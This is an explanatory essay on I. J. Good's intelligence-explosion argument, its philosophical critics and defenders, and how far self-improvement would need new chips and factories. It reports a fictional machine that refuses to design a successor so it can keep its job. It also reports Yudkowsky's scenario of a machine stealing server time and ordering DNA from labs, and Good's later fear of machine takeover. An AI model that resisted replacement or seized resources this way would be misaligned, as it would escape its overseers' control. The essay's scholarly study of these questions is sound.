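# I. J. Good's intelligence-explosion argument and whether it requires machines that act on the physical world

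## What did I. J. Good claim in 1965?

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in machine intelligence, caused by machines improving machines. The phrase comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that its designs would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) still disagree about whether he was right. They now also disagree about whether an explosion would require making new machines as well as designing them, which Good touched on only in passing. Some think it would need chip factories, power stations and robots, while others think it could run for some time on better software alone, using chips that already exist.

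Part of the disagreement comes from treating separate questions as one. An intelligence explosion may need different things to start, to keep going, and to change much outside the computers. A machine could conceivably become far more intelligent inside a data centre and still have to wait for people to construct buildings. Good did not separate these questions, but he wrote more about equipment, cost and robots than the usual quotation from him suggests.

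### The codebreaker and his paper

Irving John Good was born on 9 December 1916, according to Toon (2016) in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* His father was a Polish-Jewish watchmaker who had settled in London. Good took a doctorate at Cambridge, and during the Second World War the chess champion Hugh Alexander recruited him to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the documentary filmmaker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, describes Good as chief statistician to Alan Turing, the founder of the theory of computation, for much of the war. Good was one of the main users of Colossus, an early electronic computer. He and Turing played chess and talked about thinking machines. After the war Good joined a computer project at Manchester, and in 1967 he moved to Virginia Tech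 as a professor of statistics.

Good was a Bayesian who treated a probability as a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in. His writing about machines reflects this, as he attaches odds to his guesses and rarely claims to know.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The paper appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, and Good had drafted it in 1963 from talks he gave that winter and the previous autumn. He describes the intelligence explosion in a few paragraphs near the start and returns to it in his conclusions. Much of the paper is about the brain, including how assemblies of nerve cells might store a memory or the meaning of a sentence, and how recalling a name resembles finding a document in a library. Good thought the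 designers of an ultraintelligent machine would have to understand such things.

Good had made the argument before 1965. He set out its core in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture for IBM. Once a good enough machine existed, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He gave a fuller version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), which appeared in a volume of "partly baked ideas" by scientists that he helped to edit. In a footnote there, he traced the idea to a book review he had published in 1951.

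### The argument step by step

The 1965 passage begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A program that beats every grandmaster at chess does not meet this definition, nor does a machine that only equals the best living mathematician.

Next comes a single premise, that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Given the definition, an ultraintelligent machine must therefore be a far better designer of machines than any person. Good concludes that it could design machines better than itself. He leaves out the link, but a reader can supply it. People were good enough designers to produce the ultraintelligent machine, so a designer much better than people ought to be able to produce something better still. (That takes for granted that something better exists and that the machine can find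 it.)

Good then says there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. This is the largest step in his argument, and he gives it one sentence. An explosion requires each improved machine to design a better one, without the gains dwindling or each round taking much longer than the one before. Good does not defend any of this in the passage, and later philosophers had to add the missing premises. In the 1962 footnote, he explains that "explosive" means far faster than any science has ever developed before. He did not claim that intelligence would become infinite or that the process would never end.

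The passage ends with its most quoted line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". People could go on inventing, but they would not have to. Good adds a condition that, Barrat complains, writers often leave out. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good therefore expects people to learn from the machine how to control it, but a machine that gives honest advice on its own control is already fairly well under control. He does not address this problem in that section, though he adds a little later that the human race might become redundant.

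Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for about twice the price, in which case Bowden's comparison with ordinary brains would no longer hold.

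This is a claim about how intelligence grows with spending, and Good's thinking relies heavily on it. In the 1962 essay, the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a human baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. By 1965 he had replaced the lizard with an ape but kept the same pattern, in which getting somewhere near the human level is a long process and going past it is a short and cheap step. In 1959 he had expressed the idea as a "critical size", below which no mechanical brain would be of much use. He had no measurements to support this. His evidence was the anatomy of animal brains, which is an uncertain guide to the cost of a machine.

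Good also considered reasons why machine intelligence might stop increasing. In a note to the 1962 essay, he wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would become impossible to organise, as companies and countries do when they grow too large. He thought there were better explanations of why people are not cleverer, one being that a bigger head would make us top-heavy. If machine intelligence did have a ceiling, he wrote, the main hope of an explosion in science would lie with specially bred human geniuses. He considered it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. An editor of the volume was less sure and added a paragraph in brackets at the end. The editor wrote that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them, and that human scientists might keep an advantage where the clues come from experiences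 that nobody can translate into machine language.

### Neurons, money and new equipment

Good pictured the first ultraintelligent machine as a large and expensive physical object. He expected it to contain an artificial neural network, which is a large number of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that act on one another through connections of adjustable strength. The units would be separate pieces of hardware. Good suggested giving many of them a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, so that two nearby units would be connected when tuned to the same or close frequencies. The machine would learn by adjusting the tuning. He assumed that it would have to be "ultraparallel", with vast numbers of units working at once, because the brain is built that way, though he allowed that fast and reliable components might make this unnecessary. He also expected a large ordinary computer and a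 store of information worth millions of dollars alongside the network.

Good estimated the costs and benefits half in jest. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars. An economist had estimated that J. M. Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good used that figure as a unit and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", which is a million Keyneses, or 10¹⁷ pounds. He noted that the machine might instead do harm on that scale. He also doubted that anybody would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes, £100 million, without first seeing the machine work.

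Good's remarks on improvement bear more directly on the physical question, because he twice proposes more hardware as an alternative to designing a better machine. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He does not consider this a great obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment". Good gives the same answer to the same worry in the 1962 essay, where the machine improves itself "by becoming larger".

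The main route Good described in 1962 also involves hardware. People educate the machine, explain to it how it is built, and then have it design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good wanted the new machine both to produce more intelligence per pound spent and to have more pounds spent on it.

Good says clearly that people will build the first ultraintelligent machine. In the introduction to the 1965 paper, he writes that ultraintelligent machines will *design* the later ones. But where he sets out the explosion, in 1959, 1962 and 1965, he does not say who makes the parts, who assembles them, or where the machine gets its new equipment. He may have assumed that people would go on doing the construction work, as they did for every computer he had known, or he may not have found the question interesting.

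Good wrote about robots, but not as builders of computers. In 1962 he predicted that "low-grade robots" designed by the main machines would cause unemployment. People would give these robots orders, and the robots' "brains" would probably be in the main machines, in constant communication with the bodies. He treated the robots as a result of the explosion and listed them among its social problems, along with overpopulation. Robots that could do enough human work to cause mass unemployment could presumably also work in a computer factory, but he did not draw that conclusion. In 1965 he wrote that the first machine would be easier to educate if it were "somewhat of a robot", because what a robot does is concrete, but he did not call a body a requirement.

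Good says almost as little about how long the process would take. In the 1962 essay, he wrote that medicine and some other fields would make giant strides every month once the machines were at work, but he didn't say how quickly one machine would follow another. He went further in the 1959 lecture, reasoning that if no mechanical brain is of much use below the critical size, the world will go from having no very good machine to having large numbers of excellent ones after only "a very short transition period". He gave no figure for the length of this period. He also didn't consider how long it would take to manufacture a great many machines at his own figure of $100 million each, which is a real gap in the argument.

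Even so, Good thought in 1959 that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary general-purpose computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the short transition he expected and give people time to adapt. Many people now fear that software is the faster route, since a program can spread to existing computers without anybody building new ones.

### His dates and his later doubts

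Good's predicted dates were too early. In the 1959 lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half (roughly 13 to 30 years), provided it happened within a century at all, which he thought probable. In 1962 his guess for the whole development was 1978, offered "for what it is worth". Good's 1965 paper is more careful, calling an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected one within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. The century ended without such a machine, which counts against his sense of timing and perhaps against his low estimate of the cost of reaching human level. It is little evidence about what would happen once such a machine existed, since his argument starts from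 there.

Good seems to have become much gloomier late in life. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. According to Barrat, Good wrote one in the third person, recalling the 1965 paper's opening line about the survival of man and saying he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He wrote that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

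The evidence that Good changed his mind is second-hand, since it rests only on Barrat's account of an unpublished biography. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got his copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years. She had told him about Good's change of mind before she found the document. Her memory matches the text, and the report is probably sound.

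Barrat calls Good's change of view a U-turn, which is a little strong. In 1959 Good had already written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, and that the important task was to give them the aim of serving people. He reversed himself more clearly on rivalry between states. In 1962 he had supposed that an American machine and a Russian one would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, which might lead to world government. By 1998 he thought that nobody could stop because countries were competing with each other.

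### The modern terms

Good's neural network was a piece of equipment, so a better one would have meant new apparatus. The networks behind today's AI systems are instead very long lists of numbers in computer files, and general-purpose chips do the arithmetic.

*Training* sets those numbers. In the basic case, a program feeds the network huge amounts of text or other data, compares its output with the correct output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next attempt. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *Running* the system means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a leading system can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Its developer can then run many copies of it at once, which would not have been possible with Good's costly one-off machine.

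Both activities use *compute*. AI researchers use the word for the hardware available to develop and run AI systems, and also for the number of calculations that hardware performs. *Software* here means everything else in AI development: the algorithms, code, data, and training methods.

Better software often raises *algorithmic efficiency*, a measure of how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose one training method takes 10²⁵ calculations to reach a certain score on a test, and a newer method needs half as many. Algorithmic efficiency has doubled, so the developer's existing chips can now do work that would have required twice as many chips with the older method.

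Good's "more economical and larger machine" fits these terms fairly well. A larger machine has more compute, and a more economical one has, in part, better algorithms, though Good would also have counted cheaper components. He had already distinguished the two sources of progress in 1962, when he credited the acceleration of work on artificial intelligence to improvements in computers and in programming techniques, "especially the latter". The distinction matters more now than it did for him. A better chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chip, whereas a better training method can be used on chips already installed, though testing it also takes compute.

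## How has the argument been read, and does it hold?

Much of the later writing on Good's argument tries to supply the missing steps between a machine designing a better machine and an intelligence explosion.

### Better machines without an explosion

Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 1 on some agreed scale of intelligence and designs a successor that scores 1.5. That successor designs a better machine, and so on without end. The outcome still depends on how the size of the gains changes from one machine to the next.

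| Machines designed so far | Each gain is half the last (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 ...) | Each gain is 1/2 | Each gain is 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 2.5 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 3.5 | 7.59 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 6 | 57.7 |
| 20 | 1.999999 | 11 | 3,325 |

With halving gains, every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none ever reaches 2. With equal gains the machines improve steadily, and with 50 per cent gains they pass 3,000 by the twentieth design. The first step is identical in every column, so an observer who saw one machine design a better one could infer very little about what comes next. Good's "unquestionably" therefore needs a further premise about the size of successive gains.

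Shrinking gains do not guarantee a ceiling, either. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on get smaller every time, but their total eventually passes any number. Growth is slow, though, and the thirtieth machine in that series scores only about 4.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers has probably done the most to write the missing premise down. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

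1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales are far more cautious than Good's dates. Every premise is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

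Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too.

Premise 2 depends on an *extendible method*, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligence. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible because, as Chalmers notes, doing it better doesn't produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because a more accurate emulation still gives the same brain. But programmers usually keep improving a learning algorithm, and Chalmers expects AI to come from an extendible method or from one that soon leads to an extendible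 method.

Good's own argument appears in premise 3. Chalmers imagines a sequence of systems, each created by the one before and more intelligent than its creator by at least a fixed amount, δ. Enough steps of size δ add up to AI++. To keep the sequence going, he needs what he calls the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, the best system it can design must be at least 10 per cent better than the best its creator could design. Chalmers also describes how this could fail, since a 10 per cent gain might lead to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, these gains level off about 21 per cent above the starting point, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

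The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially shrinking increases reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because every increase has to be at least δ. His answer is correct but doesn't settle much, because it leaves open whether systems that fit the definitions will keep appearing. Chalmers more or less accepts this. He calls the proportionality thesis the key issue, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries he was answering had focused on it.

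Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the most detailed philosophical attack on the idea, Thorstad (2024) raises two objections that both seem right. First, Turing is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so his example can't show that later gains will hold up. Second, Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, though many people of Turing's time may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

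A teacher in an audience at Berkeley once offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. The teacher defined a "superteacher" as someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suspects that this fails because the capacity of pupils' brains sets a limit, and because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. Designing AI may well be different in these respects, but the two arguments have the same form, so showing a difference requires facts about AI.

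Chalmers also doesn't need to assume that intelligence is a single quantity. He needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link from it to other things people care about, such as doing science. This gives him a fairly complete list of reasons an intelligence explosion might not happen. There may be no self-amplifying capacity, because intelligence has a nearby limit, because people can't build the first system that exceeds them, or because returns diminish. Programming ability might explode without much else improving. Or systems might have the capacity and never use it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, or a decision by people or machines not to go on. Chalmers thinks such a decision is the most likely of these to prevent an explosion. Good's story about the machine that wanted to keep its job would be an example.

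In this scheme, factories and power stations matter only as resources that might run short. Chalmers grants that most feedback loops in nature stop for lack of something like energy, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. He does not consider the supply of chips in that passage. Because a hardware shortage would count as a defeater, his conclusion leaves open whether an explosion would need new hardware.

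### How long each generation takes

The table above counts machines and doesn't show how many years an explosion would take. Chalmers separates an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of *speed*, an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and the designers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The total time, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, is four years for infinitely many doublings.

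Either explosion could happen without the other, but Chalmers thinks they work especially well together. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, both intelligence and speed pass every finite level within the four years. He says the laws of physics would eventually stop this, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are close to the limit.

This is the only reading on which anything becomes infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve would become infinite, is impossible unless the time to go round the feedback loop, here the time per generation, rapidly approaches zero. He concludes that such growth is harder to get than recent economic models imply. He also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote.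 For example, if machines start with a score of 1, every generation takes a year, and the machines improve by a factor of 2, then 4, then 8, then 16, they score 2, 8, 64 and 1,024. The percentage gain rises every year, but the score is finite on any given date.

Solomonoff's kind of explosion depends on new processors, which have to be manufactured. If manufacturing adds even six months to each generation, the infinite series of doublings can't finish in four years, or in any finite time. That rules out a mathematical singularity, but not an explosion in Good's looser sense.

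### What thinking earns when it pays for more thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that worries about advanced AI, treats the argument as a question about investment. He asks what return a machine gets from using its cognitive work to improve its own cognition. That investment can go into faster hardware, a larger system or better algorithms.

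Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down. Most of the new neutrons appear at once, but a few are delayed. The output would have doubled every tenth of a second if *k* had been 1.0006 counting only the immediate neutrons. Yudkowsky uses the example to explain how a small difference in the return can lead to very different outcomes, and says he does not mean it as an argument by analogy.

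If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so *w* units of work produce only log(*w*) in improvement. Reinvesting that improvement gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so improvement nearly stops after one round of reinvestment. In Yudkowsky's version of this future, Intel stops building new factories because faster chips no longer accomplish enough to pay for them.

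Yudkowsky puts Good's explosion at the other extreme. His evidence is that human ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Further gains in intelligence apparently did not become steeply harder for natural selection to produce. Humans have also never been able to use the results of science to make their brains bigger or faster, whereas a machine could. He calls his own summary of the fossil evidence "incredibly oversimplified", and inferring what is hard for an engineer from what was hard for evolution would take a further argument.

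Even in his explosive scenario, existing hardware supports only the first stage of improvement. The machine starts by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on other people's servers, and so improves quickly "without the need to build new chip factories first". When these gains run out, it designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and uses the results to make molecular machinery and then faster processors.

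The philosopher Nick Bostrom put a similar idea into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Thorstad examines at length:

rate of intelligence change = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose a machine does its own designing, with effort proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, the growth rate is proportional to *I*, so growth is exponential and might be quite slow. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so that progress gets easier as the machine improves, the growth rate is proportional to *I*², and the curve is hyperbolic, with a vertical asymptote. In Bostrom's worked version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months,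 and becomes infinite at 18.

Bostrom cited the history of computing as evidence of falling recalcitrance. If a roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, the same effort has produced larger and larger absolute gains. Thorstad replies that the effort was nowhere near constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the amount of research needed to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, grew eighteenfold. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

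Whether the eighteenfold rise in research effort supports Thorstad depends on how intelligence grows with hardware. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, and the number added each year grows by the same factor. The effort per added transistor therefore fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. If intelligence grew in step with transistor counts, the history would still support something close to Bostrom's hyperbolic curve. If instead each doubling of transistors adds the same fixed amount of intelligence, each unit of intelligence took eighteen times as much effort by the end, and Thorstad is right.

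Growth can also fizzle without stopping. *CS 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement*, a write-up from a university course, uses one parameter for how strongly the growth of compute responds to intelligence. Above 1, intelligence explodes in finite time, and at exactly 1 it grows exponentially. Below 1, it grows as a power of time, so it keeps rising forever while its percentage growth rate falls. The write-up calls this a fizzle, but the outcome is very different from that of Yudkowsky's logarithms, which settle at 6.915.

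### Explosions without a single machine

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom mostly picture a line of machines, each designing the next. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that this picture is wrong. In a 1998 paper that Yudkowsky describes, Hanson modelled an economy where computers can run emulations of human brains, so that buying a computer amounts to hiring a skilled worker. The world economy then doubles within months, even though nobody in the model is cleverer than a human and no machine improves itself.

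Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008 on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that one project could pull far ahead of the others by improving its own system. In the 2013 paper, he describes the opposing view as an "intelligence combustion", with k just above 1, and attributes it roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description. World output has grown more or less exponentially for decades, in an economy full of clever people who reinvest what they discover. On this view, one AI system is small beside an economy of seven billion people, so it will get most of its improvements from outside. Growth will speed up as AI takes over more of the work, but gradually and everywhere.

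Existing companies provide some support for this. Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes an argument that Intel already has a direct feedback loop between its products and its own abilities, and that Google can likewise be thought of as a superintelligence that improves itself. Neither company set off an intelligence explosion, and Google's revenue, staff and servers all grew more slowly in percentage terms as the company got larger. These examples show that a feedback loop need not explode. They are weaker evidence about a loop without people, because Intel's chips help human engineers, whose number and intelligence do not double when chip performance does.

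In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler also removed the self-improving machine from the argument. He described AI as a growing collection of services, each good at some bounded task, and AI research as more tasks that such services could take over. One program might search for better network designs while others write code or run tests. Progress in AI then speeds up AI research, which is the loop Good had in mind, but no single system needs the goal of improving itself or even an understanding of how it works. Drexler's account fits how AI companies operate rather better than Good's does.

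In March 2026, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas made a related case in *Science*, treating intelligence as social. They expect the next explosion to come from many interacting AI systems and people rather than from one enormous mind. If they are right, asking when one machine will pass the human level is less useful than asking how well a large group of machines works together.

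None of this avoids the problem shown in the table of gains, because an economy or a collection of services can also run into halving returns. On Hanson's view, one would find out whether this happens by looking at the growth of the whole economy, including its factories, while on Drexler's one can at least ask about AI research separately.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes that their intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Growth of 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold increase, and even doubling every two years would take twenty. Rapid growth also tends to stop. In a well-known model from 1960, the human population becomes infinite by 2026, but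 in the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, it levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof, arguing that sustained growth of this kind looks improbable before anybody examines the evidence and therefore needs very strong evidence. The most direct published answer is *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), which separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version has much better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, similarly holds that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change what AI systems can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety. This reply is sensible, but it concedes much of Thorstad's argument.

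Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Machines that took over the research would still have only the harder ideas left to find.

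That is partly persuasive, but even if productivity per researcher falls, progress need not slow if the number of researchers grows fast enough. A new drug doesn't increase the number of chemists, whereas better AI could mean more and better AI researchers. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing research productivity. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson go further by modeling the conditions under which strong growth would occur and giving evidence from machine learning that those growth assumptions are plausible. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty of the problems rises faster than the supply of research, which researchers have tried to measure for AI software.

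Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If a machine makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Thorstad thinks search algorithms and neural networks may already be fairly close to their best possible performance. Better hardware needs mines, factories, equipment and energy, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

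Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, illustrates the point with a simulation. Intelligence in his model helps an agent choose which idea to test but does not shorten the test. An agent that always chose perfectly still needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, and 9.4 when they were quick. Luuk built this bottleneck into the model, so the result is more an illustration than evidence. He also accepts that purely digital work largely avoids the bottleneck.

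Chalmers's best answer to worries like these is that greater speed could produce much of the same effect even if intelligence stopped rising. He asks readers to imagine a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. The example is odd because much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building reactors and uranium plants, and faster thinking would not have sped up physical steps such as the setting of concrete. The answer works much better for mathematics or programming.

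Thorstad's fourth objection concerns physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, packing them more tightly produces dangerous heat, and a new chip plant costs billions. He takes this as a warning that any route to better AI will meet similar limits. Chalmers agrees that limits exist, but sees little reason to think human intelligence is near them. A high limit would also matter much less, since machines that stopped improving at a thousand times the human level would still have had an intelligence explosion. The limits Thorstad describes in detail apply to chips, so better software might get around them for a time.

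The last objection is the hardest to answer. Computer hardware has improved exponentially, but performance on most tests that might relate to intelligence has improved at best linearly. Thorstad cites a survey that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He adds that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace with hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which few people would accept. If intelligence has instead grown linearly, making it grow exponentially would require hardware or software to improve much faster than exponentially.

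*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a sceptical paper, notes that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale used to measure it, and Chalmers concedes that his own argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 rating points means an expected score of about ten to one at any level of play, so a rating that rises in a straight line represents odds that multiply. The same record looks steady when plotted as ratings but explosive when plotted as odds.

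Good's argument depends on growth in how much AI research a system can do. A program that scores a few points higher on a test might do the same research in half the time, or it might do no more than before, and we can't tell which from chess ratings. Thorstad is right that nobody has justified the word "unquestionably", but his evidence from games and weather forecasts does not measure a system's capacity for AI research.

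## Where does self-improvement depend on the physical world?

A system that is good at AI research still has to turn its ideas into better AI. Some ideas need only a few minutes on a computer that is already running, while others need a factory.

### One round of improvement

A round of improvement has four steps: designing the improvement, building it, testing it and running it. Suppose an AI system thinks of a more efficient way to train neural networks. It does the design work, reasoning and writing code, on chips in a data centre. Building includes copying the new code, which costs almost nothing, but the new method doesn't make any AI system better until a developer trains a network with it. Training a leading system can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on research and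 development (R&D) written partly by staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Testing uses existing machines too. Researchers can train small networks with the old and new methods and compare them before committing to a full training run. To run the finished system, the developer copies a file of numbers onto as many chips as it can spare, and can use the improved system for further research almost immediately.

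Now suppose the system designs a better chip. Much of the design work is again calculation, since engineers can simulate a chip before anyone makes it. Building it takes a factory, raw materials and specialised machinery. Engineers eventually have to test real chips, and if they find a fault, they may have to change the design and make another batch. Workers then have to install the chips in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling. Chan and colleagues say that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

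Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity covers only the design step. Suppose a new algorithm and a new chip each take six months to design, training with the algorithm takes another three months, and making and installing the chip takes another 24. A machine that designs a hundred times faster would cut the design time to about two days. The total time would fall from nine months to about three for the algorithm, but only from 30 months to about 24 for the chip.

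Software improvements also differ in how much they depend on the physical world. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several feedback loops, from AI that develops new tools for making chips to AI that modifies its own *harness*, the ordinary program around a neural network that gives it instructions and tools. A new harness needs no training run. Between these two are improvements to the main training run, and *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training that adjusts a finished network. Some software improvements need more contact with the world than they seem to. An AI system can change AI code and measure the result inside a data centre, but Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields like biology to rely more on slow and expensive feedback from real experiments.

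Even a data centre that never grows needs electricity and people to replace broken parts. The usual definition of a *software-driven intelligence explosion* allows for this upkeep, because it concerns growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines such an explosion as a feedback loop strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating "even with no growth in compute or human researchers".

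### Who does the building, and what for

Self-improvement can depend on the physical world to different degrees. A machine might improve itself using only existing hardware, produce designs for people to build, or have robots build them. Yudkowsky's imagined machine starts on existing servers, then relies on human labour when it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories.

An intelligence explosion that needs new chips would not necessarily need robots, because humans could build what the machine designs. Human workers already make chips and build factories from other people's plans. Without robots, though, the explosion would be delayed until people finished the construction.

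There are also three different claims that someone might make about physical action. One is that an intelligence explosion needs it to start, which means that machines could not greatly accelerate AI progress using the chips that exist at the time. Sceptics often make a claim of this kind when they ask whether AI could build better chips fast enough. The reply in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is that AI systems might become dramatically more capable through software improvements on existing hardware, without waiting for manufacturing. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.)

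That reply does not show that an explosion could *continue* without physical action. Useful software ideas might run out, or experiments might need more compute than the developer has. The time needed to design and train each new system could also stop falling. Ord expects it to reach some minimum, which would rule out a mathematical singularity but not necessarily fast growth. Faster hardware could shorten training runs further, but progress would then depend on the supply of chips again.

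The remaining claim, that an explosion needs physical action to have much effect outside computing, is much easier to defend. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to have very large effects, but they accept that even systems superhuman at nearly everything might not greatly accelerate technology, because scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and compliance with regulations all take time. They add that the delays would be uneven. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital and might both move at the speed of AI.

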